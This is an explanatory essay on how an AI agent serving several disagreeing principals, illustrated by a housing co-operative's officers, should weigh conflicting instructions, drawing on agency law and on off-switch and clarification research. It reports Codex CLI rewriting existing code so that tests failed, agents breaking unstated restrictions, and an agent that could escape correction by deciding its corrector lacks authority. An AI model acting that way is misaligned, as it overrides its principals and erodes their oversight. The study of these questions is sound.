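*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Wu, 2026) tested two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, on 40 software projects built so that an outdated instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. The agents had to add a feature to each project. Without further guidance, they followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in all but one of its 80 runs but followed the file anyway. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI also changed the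 existing code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Wu's explanation is that the model receives the file as an instruction but the code as tool output, which models learn to rank lower. When Wu added one sentence to the user's instruction file giving the existing code precedence, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. A coding convention is very different from an officer's objection, but the same remedy seems worth trying. The co-operative could tell its agent, "Treat emails from Ana, Ben and Chen as instructions of equal rank."

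It also matters who set the agent up. OpenAI notes that one person can be both developer and user. If Ana wrote the agent's standing instructions as its developer, they would outrank anything Ben typed as a user, even though the co-operative never put her above him. The officers could protect themselves by agreeing that two of the three decide and putting that rule at the developer level. Neither Ana nor Ben could then override it with a later message.

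In a long conversation, an agent can end up applying the recency rule by accident. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may shorten an overly long conversation, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and that the user may not know which parts are still available to the model. A group's original voting rule could be dropped while yesterday's argument is kept, which is a good reason to store the mandate somewhere more permanent.

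### A clear superior, two equals and two claimants

Ranking by authority works best when everyone knows who outranks whom. Suppose the co-operative's rules let its chair overrule the other officers on building work, and Ana is the chair. The agent should then go on with the courtyard, whether Ben wrote before or after her. But in OpenAI's scheme both are still users, so a developer-level instruction would have to specify Ana's position and what it covers, since the power to decide on building work might not include the power to spend the roof fund.

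Rank can also keep an old instruction in force for too long. If Ana approved the courtyard before a surveyor condemned the roof, and Ben, her junior, is the only officer who has read the survey, then Ben has the better information. OpenAI's exception for apparent mistakes gives the agent some latitude, because Ana might withdraw her approval if she knew. The agent should send her the survey before it signs, since this takes only one message and leaves the decision with her.

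When two people of equal rank disagree, seniority can't settle whose instruction counts, and choosing the later one is arbitrary. One could break the tie in favour of whoever says "stop", since a corrigible agent accepts shutdown. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's revised text has a new section instructing the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown. If an agent is about to delete a shared archive, letting any one member halt it seems right.

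In the courtyard example, the same rule would give Ben a veto, because the order lapses on Friday if the agent halts completely, and that cancels the project. Ben may be entitled to stop the agent without being entitled to cancel the project. Unless the mandate has a rule for this, the agent should conclude that the group has not yet given it a valid instruction about the order, and that neither Ana nor Ben can give one alone.

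Rank helps even less when two people claim the same office. Suppose only the co-operative's treasurer may sign or cancel orders. Ben held the post until the spring election, which a fourth member, Dana, says she won. Ben says the election was void because the notice went out late. Dana tells the agent to sign an order and Ben tells it to cancel. Both accept that the treasurer decides, but the agent doesn't know which of them is treasurer. The recency rule would let either of them win by writing again. OpenAI tells its models to check with the user before costly actions when the source of an instruction is unclear, but here each claimant would confirm their own authority.

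There is a good case for letting the agent recognise the rightful treasurer. If it refuses to consider the question, it will in practice obey whoever has the password, so a usurper could take it over just by locking the real treasurer out of the account. Agents already need to make simpler judgements of this kind, such as rejecting a forged email. Sometimes the answer is clear, as when the minutes record 40 votes for Dana and 12 for Ben and nobody disputes the election. An agent that still treats the two claims as equal is helping Ben.

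On the invented courtyard figures, the agent also does better to follow one person than to hold once it is fairly confident who the rightful treasurer is. If the group will settle on whatever the treasurer wants, signing beats holding when the agent is more than 80% sure that Dana is the treasurer, and cancelling beats holding when it is more than 75% sure that Ben is.

But the table leaves out what happens when people know that an agent decides this way. Much of the agent's evidence would come from the claimants, who would compete to supply it with convincing documents. Many organisations may also use the same model, so one flaw in its judgement could affect many disputes at once. Most importantly, an agent that is free to decide who its principal is can escape correction by deciding, perhaps sincerely, that the person correcting it has no authority.

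OpenAI's rules discourage such independence. The 2025 text forbids the assistant to act as an enforcer of laws or morality. The revised text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI also wrote that it doesn't want control of AI concentrated in the hands of a few. That aim gives some support to both sides, because an agent could help someone seize control either by blindly obeying whoever holds the password or by choosing the wrong claimant and then refusing to listen to anyone else.

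A reasonable compromise is to let the agent apply a rule when both claimants accept the rule and the relevant facts. If Ben and Dana agree that the members elect the treasurer, that the election was valid and that Dana got more votes, the agent can treat her as treasurer even if Ben keeps sending orders. If they disagree about whether late notice voids an election, the members or a court should settle it, and the agent should accept the result even if it expected a different one. Until then, the agent should not sign or cancel anything on either claimant's word alone, and it should tell them both so.

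Someone acting in bad faith could exploit this. Ben might dispute an election he knows he lost, because if the question stays open past Friday and the agent does nothing, he gets the cancellation he wants.

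## What human agents must do when their principals fall out

Brokers, lawyers, trustees and civil servants have acted for divided principals for centuries, and many of their rules come from disputes in which somebody lost money. American law is convenient to study because so many of its rules are written down. A British housing co-operative would fall under different law, and its own rulebook would usually come first.

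### Authority that ends before anyone revokes it

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises US case law in volumes called Restatements. Under its *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act. The agent must hold this belief when it acts. If the officers approved the courtyard in March, that approval authorises the agent to sign in June only if it still reasonably believes they want it to.

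A principal can normally revoke an agent's authority even if the two agreed otherwise, and the revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Ben's message therefore can't make the trench unauthorised after the fact. Authority also ends without revocation once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal "no longer would assent". If the agent reads a survey condemning the roof, it may have to stop before any officer tells it to.

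Under these rules, an agent can lose authority because of something it infers, but it can gain authority only from something the principal has communicated. An agent that guesses Chen would prefer to mend the roof might reasonably doubt that the group still supports the courtyard, but the guess wouldn't authorise it to order roof tiles.

The rules don't specify how sure the agent has to be. In the invented calculation, there was a 69% chance that the group still backed the work after Ben's objection. That might well be enough for a reasonable belief, in which case the agent still had authority to sign, even though holding off had the lower expected loss and so may have been more sensible.

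It's harder to say whose assent matters. The Restatement allows two or more people to appoint one agent as co-principals, but its one-sentence rule about co-principals includes no method for choosing between them. Another rule requires agents to follow all of their principal's lawful instructions, which is impossible once Ana says to continue the work and Ben says to stop.

The problem is smaller if the co-operative itself is the principal. The officers are then people it has chosen to give instructions on its behalf, and its rulebook should determine which instructions count as the co-operative's. If two officers must agree to stop a project, Ben's message alone wouldn't end the agent's authority.

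An agent that acts for several principals in a deal between them has extra duties to treat each of them fairly and in good faith, tell each about the others, and disclose any other facts it should know would affect their judgement. This rule is meant for cases such as a broker who acts for both buyer and seller. It isn't meant for the courtyard order, which is a deal with an outsider, but it would be a good rule for a bot that Ana and Ben instruct in private.

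An agent's signature can bind the co-operative even after the agent's actual authority has ended, if the co-operative gave the supplier reason to believe the agent was authorised. Lawyers call this apparent authority. If the co-operative revokes the agent's authority on Wednesday and the agent still signs on Friday, the co-operative may owe the money unless someone has told the supplier about the revocation.

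### Two partners with one vote each

Two American cases about evenly split partnerships had seemingly contradictory results. In *National Biscuit Co. v. Stroud* (1959), the North Carolina Supreme Court heard a case about a grocery that Stroud and Freeman ran together. Stroud told a bread supplier that he wouldn't be personally responsible for any more bread it sold to the shop. Several months later Freeman ordered more anyway, and the supplier delivered $171.04 worth in under three weeks.

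The court held, with one judge dissenting, that Stroud was liable for the bread. State law allowed a majority of the partners to settle ordinary matters, and one of two partners is not a majority, so Stroud had no power to stop Freeman buying bread. The court treated buying bread as ordinary business for a grocery that was still a "going concern".

The Idaho Supreme Court's *Summers v. Dooley* (1971) involved two partners who collected rubbish. When either couldn't work, he paid for his own replacement. In 1966 Summers wanted to hire a third man and Dooley refused. Summers hired him anyway, spent more than $11,000 of his own money, and sued Dooley for $6,000, arguing that Dooley had kept profits from the extra man's work.

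Summers recovered only half of one $966.72 expense. Idaho's statute on ordinary matters was worded almost identically to North Carolina's, but the court read it as requiring a majority for disputed business decisions. It quoted an old treatise's rule that when partners are equally divided, "those who forbid a change must have their way". It also stressed that Dooley had objected throughout.

The results can be reconciled, because in each case the partner who wanted to change how the business ran lost. Stroud wanted a grocery to stop buying bread, and Summers wanted to add a third man to a rubbish business that had run on two. The courts' reasoning still differs, since the lack of a majority meant in North Carolina that nobody could stop Freeman, and in Idaho that nobody could authorise Summers. The claimants were also in different positions. National Biscuit was an outsider that had delivered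 goods, although it knew about Stroud's objection, while Summers wanted money from his own partner.

Both courts decided who should pay after the dispute. Neither had to decide what a shop assistant should do if Freeman said to order bread and Stroud said not to. The assistant would need to know that before the order was due.

Suppose the same rules applied to the co-operative, although it isn't a partnership. With Chen away, Ana and Ben are split one to one, and neither has the two votes needed for a majority of the three officers. If we describe the order as the next routine purchase in a courtyard rebuild already under way, Ben can't block it alone, just as Stroud couldn't. If we describe the co-operative's business as looking after its buildings, and a new courtyard as a departure from that, Ana can't commit the group alone, just as Summers couldn't. The trench supports Ana's description,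 but only if the officers had authorised the digging.

The outcome under the statutes depends even more on that history. North Carolina's also required all the partners to consent to any act that broke an agreement between them. So if all three officers really had agreed to rebuild, all three would have to agree to stop, and Ben and Chen couldn't stop the work without Ana. A later Idaho statute, which FindLaw reproduces, requires everyone's consent for acts outside the ordinary course of business. If the officers never agreed, and rebuilding a courtyard isn't ordinary business, Ana needs consent from both Ben and Chen before she can go on. A phone call to Chen would be enough to settle things only if the order is an ordinary matter and no earlier agreement covers it.

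### Lawyers whose clients fall out

A lawyer who acts for several clients in one matter is in much the same position as the agent. Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.7*, a model for the states' own rules, there is a conflict of interest if acting for one client would be directly adverse to another. There is also one if there's a significant risk that duties to one client will materially limit the lawyer's work for another. The lawyer may carry on only if four conditions hold:

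- The lawyer reasonably believes they can represent each client competently and diligently.
- The law allows it.
- The clients aren't making claims against each other in the same proceeding.
- Each affected client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing.

Under the official comments in the Missouri Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules* (1985), a lawyer must ordinarily withdraw if a conflict emerges partway through the work, unless the clients consent. If joint representation fails because the clients' interests are irreconcilable, the lawyer must ordinarily stop acting for all of them. Washington State Bar News' *Common Problems With Common Representation* (2022) describes the "hot potato" rule, which forbids a lawyer to drop a current client to cure a conflict. By analogy, the AI agent couldn't choose to work for Ana and treat Ben as an outsider.

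Many disagreements fall short of this. The comments allow a lawyer to act for people whose interests are broadly aligned and to look for common ground between them, but not to act for both sides of a negotiation if their interests are "fundamentally antagonistic". Ana and Ben both want well-kept buildings but disagree about which job comes first. A lawyer could probably help them reach a compromise if all the officers consented.

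A client can also withdraw consent at any time. Whether the lawyer can keep acting for the others depends on the nature of the conflict, whether circumstances have materially changed, what the other clients reasonably expected, and how much harm stopping would do. Ben would presumably have a better case for halting everyone's work if a surveyor had just condemned the roof than if he had lost interest in the courtyard.

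Under the comments, a client's open-ended consent to future conflicts is ordinarily ineffective, because the client is unlikely to have understood the risks. By that standard, the phrase "as we all agree" would not permit the agent to do whatever it thinks best in a dispute.

In the courtyard example, withdrawing before Friday would favour Ben, just as doing nothing would. But the comments tell lawyers who stop representing one of two conflicting clients to minimise harm to clients, so a careful lawyer might first pay to keep the supplier's slot, or warn all three officers while they still had time to act.

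In *A Clumsy Couple*, Leveque argues that these rules fit business deals poorly because their drafters largely had litigators in mind. A judge can postpone a hearing while the clients find new lawyers, but a supplier doesn't have to wait.

### Handing the question to a court

Sometimes two people claim something that an intermediary is holding. Suppose an insurer owes a payout on a man's life, and both his widow and his former wife demand it. If the insurer pays one and a court later favours the other, it may have to pay twice. To avoid this, it can use a procedure called interpleader, in which it sues both claimants, usually pays the money into court and asks the judge to decide who should have it. Once the judge releases the insurer from the case, the claimants argue it between themselves.

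This suits the dispute in which Ben and Dana both claim to be treasurer. If both demanded control of the co-operative's bank account, the bank could ask a court to decide instead of judging the election itself. Courts traditionally required the holder of the disputed money to have no claim of its own, which gives the claimants some reason to trust it. Courts also often let a neutral holder deduct its legal costs from that money, so neutrality has a downside whoever wins, much as holding the order does.

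The original courtyard dispute fits less well, because Ana and Ben disagree about what the co-operative should buy with the money rather than each claiming it for themselves. A court can keep money safe for a year, but the supplier's slot would still expire on Friday.

### Governing without a majority

In a parliamentary system, civil servants work for ministers, who need the support of a majority in parliament. After an inconclusive election, there may be no such majority for weeks. Under a custom called the caretaker convention, the outgoing ministers stay in office but avoid decisions that would bind their successors. The convention applies mainly to ministers, but it also limits officials indirectly, because it limits what ministers can properly ask them to do.

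The UK government's Cabinet Manual expects ministers to put off major policy decisions, large or contentious contracts and some senior appointments, unless the delay would harm the national interest or waste public money. New Zealand's equivalent is more useful to an agent because it puts the options in order. When it's unclear who will govern next, ordinary business continues. For anything significant or controversial, ministers should:

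1. Put the decision off if they can.
2. Otherwise make a temporary arrangement that doesn't commit the next government.
3. If that's impossible too, consult the other parties to find out whether a majority in parliament would support the decision.

An agent following that order would keep paying routine bills and fence off the trench. It would treat the supplier's order as a large contract and pay to hold the slot, since merely postponing the decision would let the order lapse. If the supplier refused, the agent would try to reach Chen.

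The convention depends on everyone expecting a new government eventually. Belgium went 541 days without one in 2010 and 2011, and its caretaker government, with parliament's support, went beyond routine business by passing a budget and joining the military campaign in Libya. If the officers never settled their dispute, the agent would gradually face the same pressure to make decisions it was supposed to leave alone.

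### Where the rules agree and where they part

| Position | Who settles the dispute | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Agent under the Restatement | The principal | The agent acts only while it reasonably believes the principal wants it to |
| Evenly split partners | A majority, if one forms | Existing business goes on and changes wait |
| Lawyer with joint clients | The clients, or a court | The lawyer withdraws from all of them unless they consent |
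| Holder of disputed property | A court | The holder hands the property over |
| Civil servant with no majority government | Parliament | Routine work goes on and major commitments wait |

None of these rules lets the intermediary decide the dispute on its merits, even when it knows more about the matter than the people it serves. They also don't apply the recency rule between equals. Freeman won, but not because he placed his order after Stroud objected, and an insurer facing rival claims doesn't pay whichever claimant called last.

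The rules for human agents differ about what should happen if nobody decides. The partnership cases and the caretaker convention preserve existing arrangements, while the rule for lawyers favours leaving. This is probably because clients can hire another lawyer next week, but a country can't replace its civil service. Whether an AI agent should withdraw might therefore depend on how easily someone could replace it. If it only drafts letters for the co-operative, leaving does little harm. A shared bot that holds the group's files, passwords and supplier contacts is more like a civil service, and should probably keep the routine work going.

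### Whether the rules suit software

Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook on agency law that a machine or computer program can't legally be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. The rules for human agents therefore don't bind the courtyard agent directly, but they might still be a good guide to how developers should design it.

Much of the case for applying agency law to AI agents comes from *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026). Human and AI agents both receive incomplete instructions, know things their principals don't, and have to exercise discretion. Agency law already requires agents to interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes to seek clarification. Kolt also notes that one agent may serve several co-principals, though that part of his article is mostly about agents that appoint other agents.

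Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law*, show how the comparison works in a small case. Someone tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail, to arrive by 10 a.m., for up to $100. The postal service costs $75 and a private courier $95. If the post has been unreliable lately, choosing the courier is probably reasonable, and the agent has implied authority to do it. If the agent spends $150, it may have to pay the extra $50 itself. An AI agent could follow this reasoning, but it has no money to pay the $50.

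Cheong, Hua and colleagues think in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that that difference and others make the legal analogy unsafe. Software has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability can't deter it. When something goes wrong, it is hard to trace the cause through the companies that trained the model, hosted it and built the product. They also argue that it is unclear who the principal is, because these companies all shape what the agent does.

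Cheong and colleagues read agency law as requiring an agent with more than one principal to get informed consent from each. The three officers could consent to sharing an agent, but they could hardly give informed consent to a developer's instructions they never see. Riedl and Desai worry about an agent whose maker has a deal with a particular seller. If the courtyard agent's maker earned a commission on the supplier's order, the maker would have an interest in the agent signing, whatever Ana and Ben wanted.

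The objection about liability is a strong reason not to rely on agency law to hold an AI agent to account. It is a much weaker reason not to copy the law's rules, since a developer can train an agent to tell both officers about a conflict without threatening to sue it. But the law probably gives human agents so much discretion partly because they can be made to pay for abusing it. If an AI agent can't be, the officers may bear the losses from its mistakes. It would therefore make sense to give it less discretion than a human broker would have under the same instructions, unless its developer or an insurer agreed to cover those losses.

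Resignation is also harder to carry over to AI agents. A human agent can always give up its authority by telling the principal. An AI agent may have no way to hand back a task, and even if it does, Ana could open a new session a minute later and tell a fresh copy only her side. Resigning would then let whoever restarted the agent first decide. A better design would let the agent decline the disputed decision, keep doing the undisputed work, and leave a record of the disagreement that any later copy would read.

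Speed weakens the legal safeguards too. Kolt argues that conventional monitoring and enforcement might fail for agents that work at unprecedented speed and scale. If Ana gives a clerk an order to post at nine and the clerk posts it at five, Ben has eight hours to object. An AI agent could sign within seconds, before Ben could object. But the same agent can message all three officers and search the co-operative's rulebook in those few seconds, and its developer can make it wait before signing.

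When a model is used at scale, any flaw in its judgement affects many disputes. But a developer that can study many of those disputes may notice the flaw sooner than a court would, since courts see only the disputes that somebody pays to bring. The developer can then correct it everywhere at once.

It's less clear how rules on conflicts of interest apply to a model that serves so many people. Under the comments to Rule 1.7, law firms should have procedures for discovering conflicts, and the Restatement forbids an agent to deal with its principal on behalf of an adverse party without consent. The courtyard agent and the supplier's sales agent might be copies of the same model. If they share no information or instructions, they may be no more compromised than two lawyers who went to the same law school. But the officers have good reason to want to know if the agents share a memory, or a developer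 with a stake in the sale.

Most of all, the agent lacks a court that can rule by Friday. Before the work starts, the co-operative could name someone to decide instead whenever the officers are deadlocked, such as its solicitor or the chair of a neighbouring co-operative. The agent could then send that person both officers' messages and the supplier's deadline, and follow the answer. Business partners sometimes put a similar clause in their agreements.

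## When to ask, when to guess and when to wait

If the officers haven't named anyone to break a deadlock, the agent has to ask them, wait for them or guess what they would decide. The best choice depends on how sure the agent is, how much harm a mistake would do and how likely anyone is to answer in time.

### What the courtyard figures imply

Let *p* be the chance that the group settles on going on. With the invented losses from the start, in thousands of pounds, the expected losses are:

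- 10(1 − *p*) for signing the order
- 8*p* for cancelling it
- 2 for holding for a week

Holding is better than signing when 10(1 − *p*) > 2, so when *p* is below 0.8, and better than cancelling when 8*p* > 2, so when *p* is above 0.25. The agent should therefore sign if *p* is above 0.8, cancel if it is below 0.25, and hold in between.

After Ben's objection, *p* was about 0.69, which is inside that range, so holding had a lower expected loss than signing (2 against 3.1). But the figure for holding is right only if a week is long enough for the officers to decide. If they haven't decided by then, the agent has lost 2 and still has to guess.

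Let *r* be the chance of an answer within the week. If the answer comes, the total loss is 2. If it doesn't, and the agent then signs because signing is still the better guess, the expected loss is 2 + 3.1. On average, holding therefore costs:

$$2 + 3.1(1 - r)$$

Signing immediately carries a loss of 3.1. Holding reduces the loss only if 3.1*r* is more than 2, so *r*, the chance of hearing from the officers, has to exceed about 0.65. If the agent thinks that chance is even, it does better to sign on Friday than to wait a week.

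The same steps give the required chance of an answer for other values of *p*:

| Chance that the group goes on | Best guess | Expected loss from guessing | Chance of an answer needed to justify holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Cancel | 2.4 | 83% |
| 0.40 | Cancel | 3.2 | 63% |
| 0.50 | Cancel | 4.0 | 50% |
| 0.60 | Sign | 4.0 | 50% |
| 0.69 | Sign | 3.1 | 65% |
| 0.75 | Sign | 2.5 | 80% |

The requirement is lowest, at 45%, when *p* is about 0.56 and the two guesses are equally bad. It rises towards 100% at either end of the range, because an agent that is nearly sure has little to gain from an answer.

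If holding for a second week adds another loss of 2, and the chance of an answer stays the same each week, the average loss from holding until someone answers is 2/*r*. That is less than 3.1 under exactly the condition that made holding right for the first week, so holding would also be right for the second. In practice the chance probably falls, because officers who ignored a message for a week are likely to ignore it for another, so the agent should lower *r*.

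The calculation also assumes that the agent learns nothing about *p* from silence, and that the supplier will still accept the order on the same terms a week later. The agent can check the terms with one email.

Asking the officers and holding the supplier's slot are separate decisions, because holding the slot costs 2 and sending a message costs almost nothing. If the agent writes to the officers on Monday and has a 40% chance of an answer by Friday, its expected loss falls from 3.1 to about 1.9, even if it plans to sign when nobody replies. It should ask at once and delay paying the holding fee for as long as the supplier allows.

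### Why an uncertain agent gains by deferring

There is a well-known mathematical argument for leaving the decision to a person. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot that could disable its own off switch would have a reason to leave it alone. The robot wants whatever is best for a person, but isn't sure what that is. It has a plan that is worth *u* to the person, and *u* could be negative. The robot can:

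- carry out the plan without asking, which is worth *u*
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the plan and wait while the person either allows it or switches the robot off

A person who knows *u* and chooses sensibly will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth *u* or 0, whichever is larger. A robot that doesn't ask has to rely on the average. It goes ahead if the plan is good on average, and otherwise switches itself off. Waiting is at least as good:

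$$E[\max(u, 0)] \geq \max(E[u], 0)$$

*E* is the average over all the values the robot thinks *u* might have. Whatever *u* is, max(*u*, 0) is at least *u* and at least 0, so its average can't be lower than 0 or the average of *u*. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem that free information never lowers the expected result of a rational choice.

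In the courtyard, *u* is the value of signing compared with cancelling. It is +8 if the group settles on going on and −10 if it settles on stopping. With *p* at 0.69, signing is worth 2.42 on average, so an agent that couldn't ask would sign. An agent that could get a free and correct answer would expect 5.52. The difference, 3.1, is the most an answer can be worth to the agent, and it matches the figure in the calculation about holding.

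The result assumes that the person knows whether the plan is good for them and acts on that knowledge. If they decide by flipping a coin, waiting can't help. It also assumes that the robot is unsure about *u*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the robot is certain, deferring is optimal only when the person is perfectly rational. In their example, a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

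The game also assumes that the person's answer is immediate and free, but Ana and Ben have jobs and Chen is away. If asking carries a fee of 2 and a reply is uncertain, deferring can be the worse choice even when all three officers are perfectly sensible.

### When the principal is wrong or knows less

The main objection to deferring rests on the fact that people sometimes give wrong orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who knows what they want but sometimes orders the wrong thing. It compares a robot that always follows the latest order with one that uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then does whatever best fits the estimate. The paper proves that the best version of the second robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. As the second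 robot learns more, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are right.

This is a good argument for some guessing. If the courtyard needs 40 slabs and Ana types 400, an agent that orders 400 is not respecting her wishes.

But the proof assumes the robot has a correct model of what the person could care about. In simulations, a robot whose model left out something important obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features was more obedient, which is a safer mistake.

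Ben's message shows how an incomplete model could mislead the agent. If the agent assumes that Ben cares only about paving, planting and drains, it can't explain "stop and save the money for the roof", so it would treat the message as a mistake. Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect an incomplete model. Under one common method of estimating preferences, a robot with a good model should almost always obey the first order it receives. If a robot's calculations favor disobeying early on, its model may be missing something, and they suggest that it obey. They conclude that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

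A group makes the problem worse if the agent can't tell its members apart. If Ana says "go on" and Ben says "stop", an agent that treats them as the same user will see one very erratic person. In Milli and colleagues' model, the more erratic the person is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying. Two sensible people who disagree could therefore lead the agent to ignore them both.

The principal and the agent may also know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

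| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1, because the code fails harmlessly | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on 1.0, and the average result is 1. The assistant does better, averaging 1.75, if it runs old code without asking and waits only with new code. So a helpful agent can have a good reason not to defer, even to a perfectly rational person.

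The example depends on the assistant being unable to explain itself. If it could tell the person which code it had, the person would allow only the two combinations that work, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. Partial communication is less predictable, and they found cases in which a limited message made the best policy defer less.

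An agent that asks the officers only "Shall I sign?" is like the assistant that can't describe its code. The agent knows the supplier's terms, the cost of holding and perhaps what is in the roof survey, and it should send all of that with the question.

### Three people and one off switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left adding a second human to future work. A simple extension to three overseers shows what additional people can contribute. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plan is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 otherwise. Each overseer judges correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

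| What the agent does | Chance a good plan goes ahead | Chance a bad plan goes ahead | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 100% | 100% | 6.0 |
| Obeys one overseer | 90% | 10% | 7.0 |
| Stops if any of the three objects | 72.9% | 0.1% | 5.8 |
| Follows the majority | 97.2% | 2.8% | 7.7 |

The majority is right when at least two of the three are right, which has a probability of 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. The average value is then 8 × 0.972 − 2 × 0.028 ≈ 7.7, compared with 8 for a perfect overseer.

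Giving each overseer a veto is worse than asking nobody, because at least one of three careful people will wrongly object to a good plan 27% of the time. With these error rates, a veto is better than a majority vote only if the loss from a bad plan exceeds 360, or 36 times the gain from a good one. Deleting the only copy of an archive might cause a loss that large, but ordering paving wouldn't.

Asking three overseers helps less if they make the same mistakes. If all three rely on one faulty survey and always err together, the majority is no better than a single overseer, and the average falls back to 7.0. If two of the three stop checking and approve whatever the agent sends, the majority approves everything. The agent then has a record of their consent, but the average falls to 6.0, the same as if it had not asked.

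Asking also takes people's time. The agent can get the same result as a majority vote of three people by asking two and going to the third only if they disagree. This happens 18% of the time, so the agent asks 2.18 questions on average. If the time each question takes is worth more than about 0.6, asking just one person is better, and if it is worth more than 1, the agent should ask nobody.

All this arithmetic relies on the plan having the same value, *u*, for everyone. The overseers are like three thermometers in one room, so if they disagree, at least one is wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the assumption explicit by describing *u* as a random draw that the human can see and the robot can't.

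Ana and Ben may not be estimating the same thing. Suppose signing the order is worth +10 to Ana, −30 to Ben and +1 to Chen, and each knows their own value exactly. Ana and Chen will approve, but the total is −19. If the order were worth −5 to Ben instead, the vote would be the same but the total would be +6. The vote shows only that two people want the order and one doesn't. It no longer helps the agent find out whether *u* is positive, because there is no single *u*.

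Adding up the three values wouldn't settle the matter either, because that requires a common scale for Ana's pleasure in the courtyard and Ben's worry about the roof, and a reason to give them equal weight. The off-switch game provides neither. Better judgement doesn't help. Three overseers who share *u* and are each right 99% of the time will all agree in 97% of cases, but people with different aims will keep disagreeing however well they judge. If three careful people have read the same survey and still disagree, they probably want different things.

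The courtyard thresholds partly avoid this problem because *p* is the chance that the group decides to continue, whatever its members privately want. An agent can estimate *p* if the group has a way of making decisions. But the losses of 10, 8 and 2 are for the co-operative as a whole and leave out how the officers would share them.

### How often agents ask, and what an answer is worth

In practice, agents often don't ask. *AM-Bench* paired five recent models with four harnesses, the programs that give a model its context and manage its tools. Each pairing attempted 48 tasks in seven versions, one with full instructions and six with something vague or missing, and ran each version three times. Agents asked for clarification in about 9–11% of the underspecified runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6% with the fourth, NullClaw. The harness affected this rate more than the model did,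 so the co-operative could change how often its agent asks without changing the model.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate how well the agents would have done with answers, the researchers took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the fully specified task. An agent succeeded only if it finished the task and followed the task's restrictions, including any that the instructions left out.

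| What was wrong with the instructions | Success as observed | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal vague | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Background vague | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Background missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Restrictions vague | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Restrictions missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents succeeded 76.5% of the time with full instructions, so answers to the questions they actually asked would recover only part of the success lost to incomplete instructions. This estimate is also generous because it assumes that each answer supplies all the missing information.

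The last row matters most for a group. When the instructions left out the restrictions, agents still finished 77.5% of tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but every finished task broke a restriction. An agent that doesn't know what to produce gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but a restriction it hasn't been told about doesn't stop it. Ben might have had a condition, such as that the courtyard mustn't use the roof money. An agent that never heard this could finish the courtyard and have no reason to ask him anything.

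*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured how the value of an answer changes during a task. The experimenters switched off the agents' ability to ask and gave them the missing information themselves, at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected length of the task. They ran more than 6,000 trials on 84 underspecified tasks. On one of the three benchmarks they used, the score was the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

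| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input, such as which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| At 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An answer about the goal was worth 0.38 early on, but only 0.10 by 30% of the way through. Information about inputs lost its value more slowly, but receiving it at 90% left agents worse off than never receiving it. Some of these averages come from only a handful of combinations of task and model, so the exact figures are uncertain. Agents on this benchmark did equally badly whether or not they received missing restrictions. On a benchmark of software repairs, agents that received information about restrictions at 90% scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for those that never received it.

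The researchers explain the decline by how much of the agent's work already depends on the missing point. If *C* is the share of its actions so far that depend on it, then an answer at time *t* is worth at most:

$$V(t) \leq V(0)\,(1 - C(t))$$

The formula assumes that past actions can't be undone, which fits digging a trench better than writing a draft. In the courtyard case, the best time to ask the officers whether the roof comes first was before anyone dug. It is still worth asking now, because the agent hasn't signed the largest commitment. Once it has signed, the officers' answer may be useful only for working out how much they have lost.

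In 300 sessions on office tasks where the researchers did let agents ask, the agents tended to ask too late. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, with its first question halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models are about a year old, but the low rates in *AM-Bench* come from newer models.

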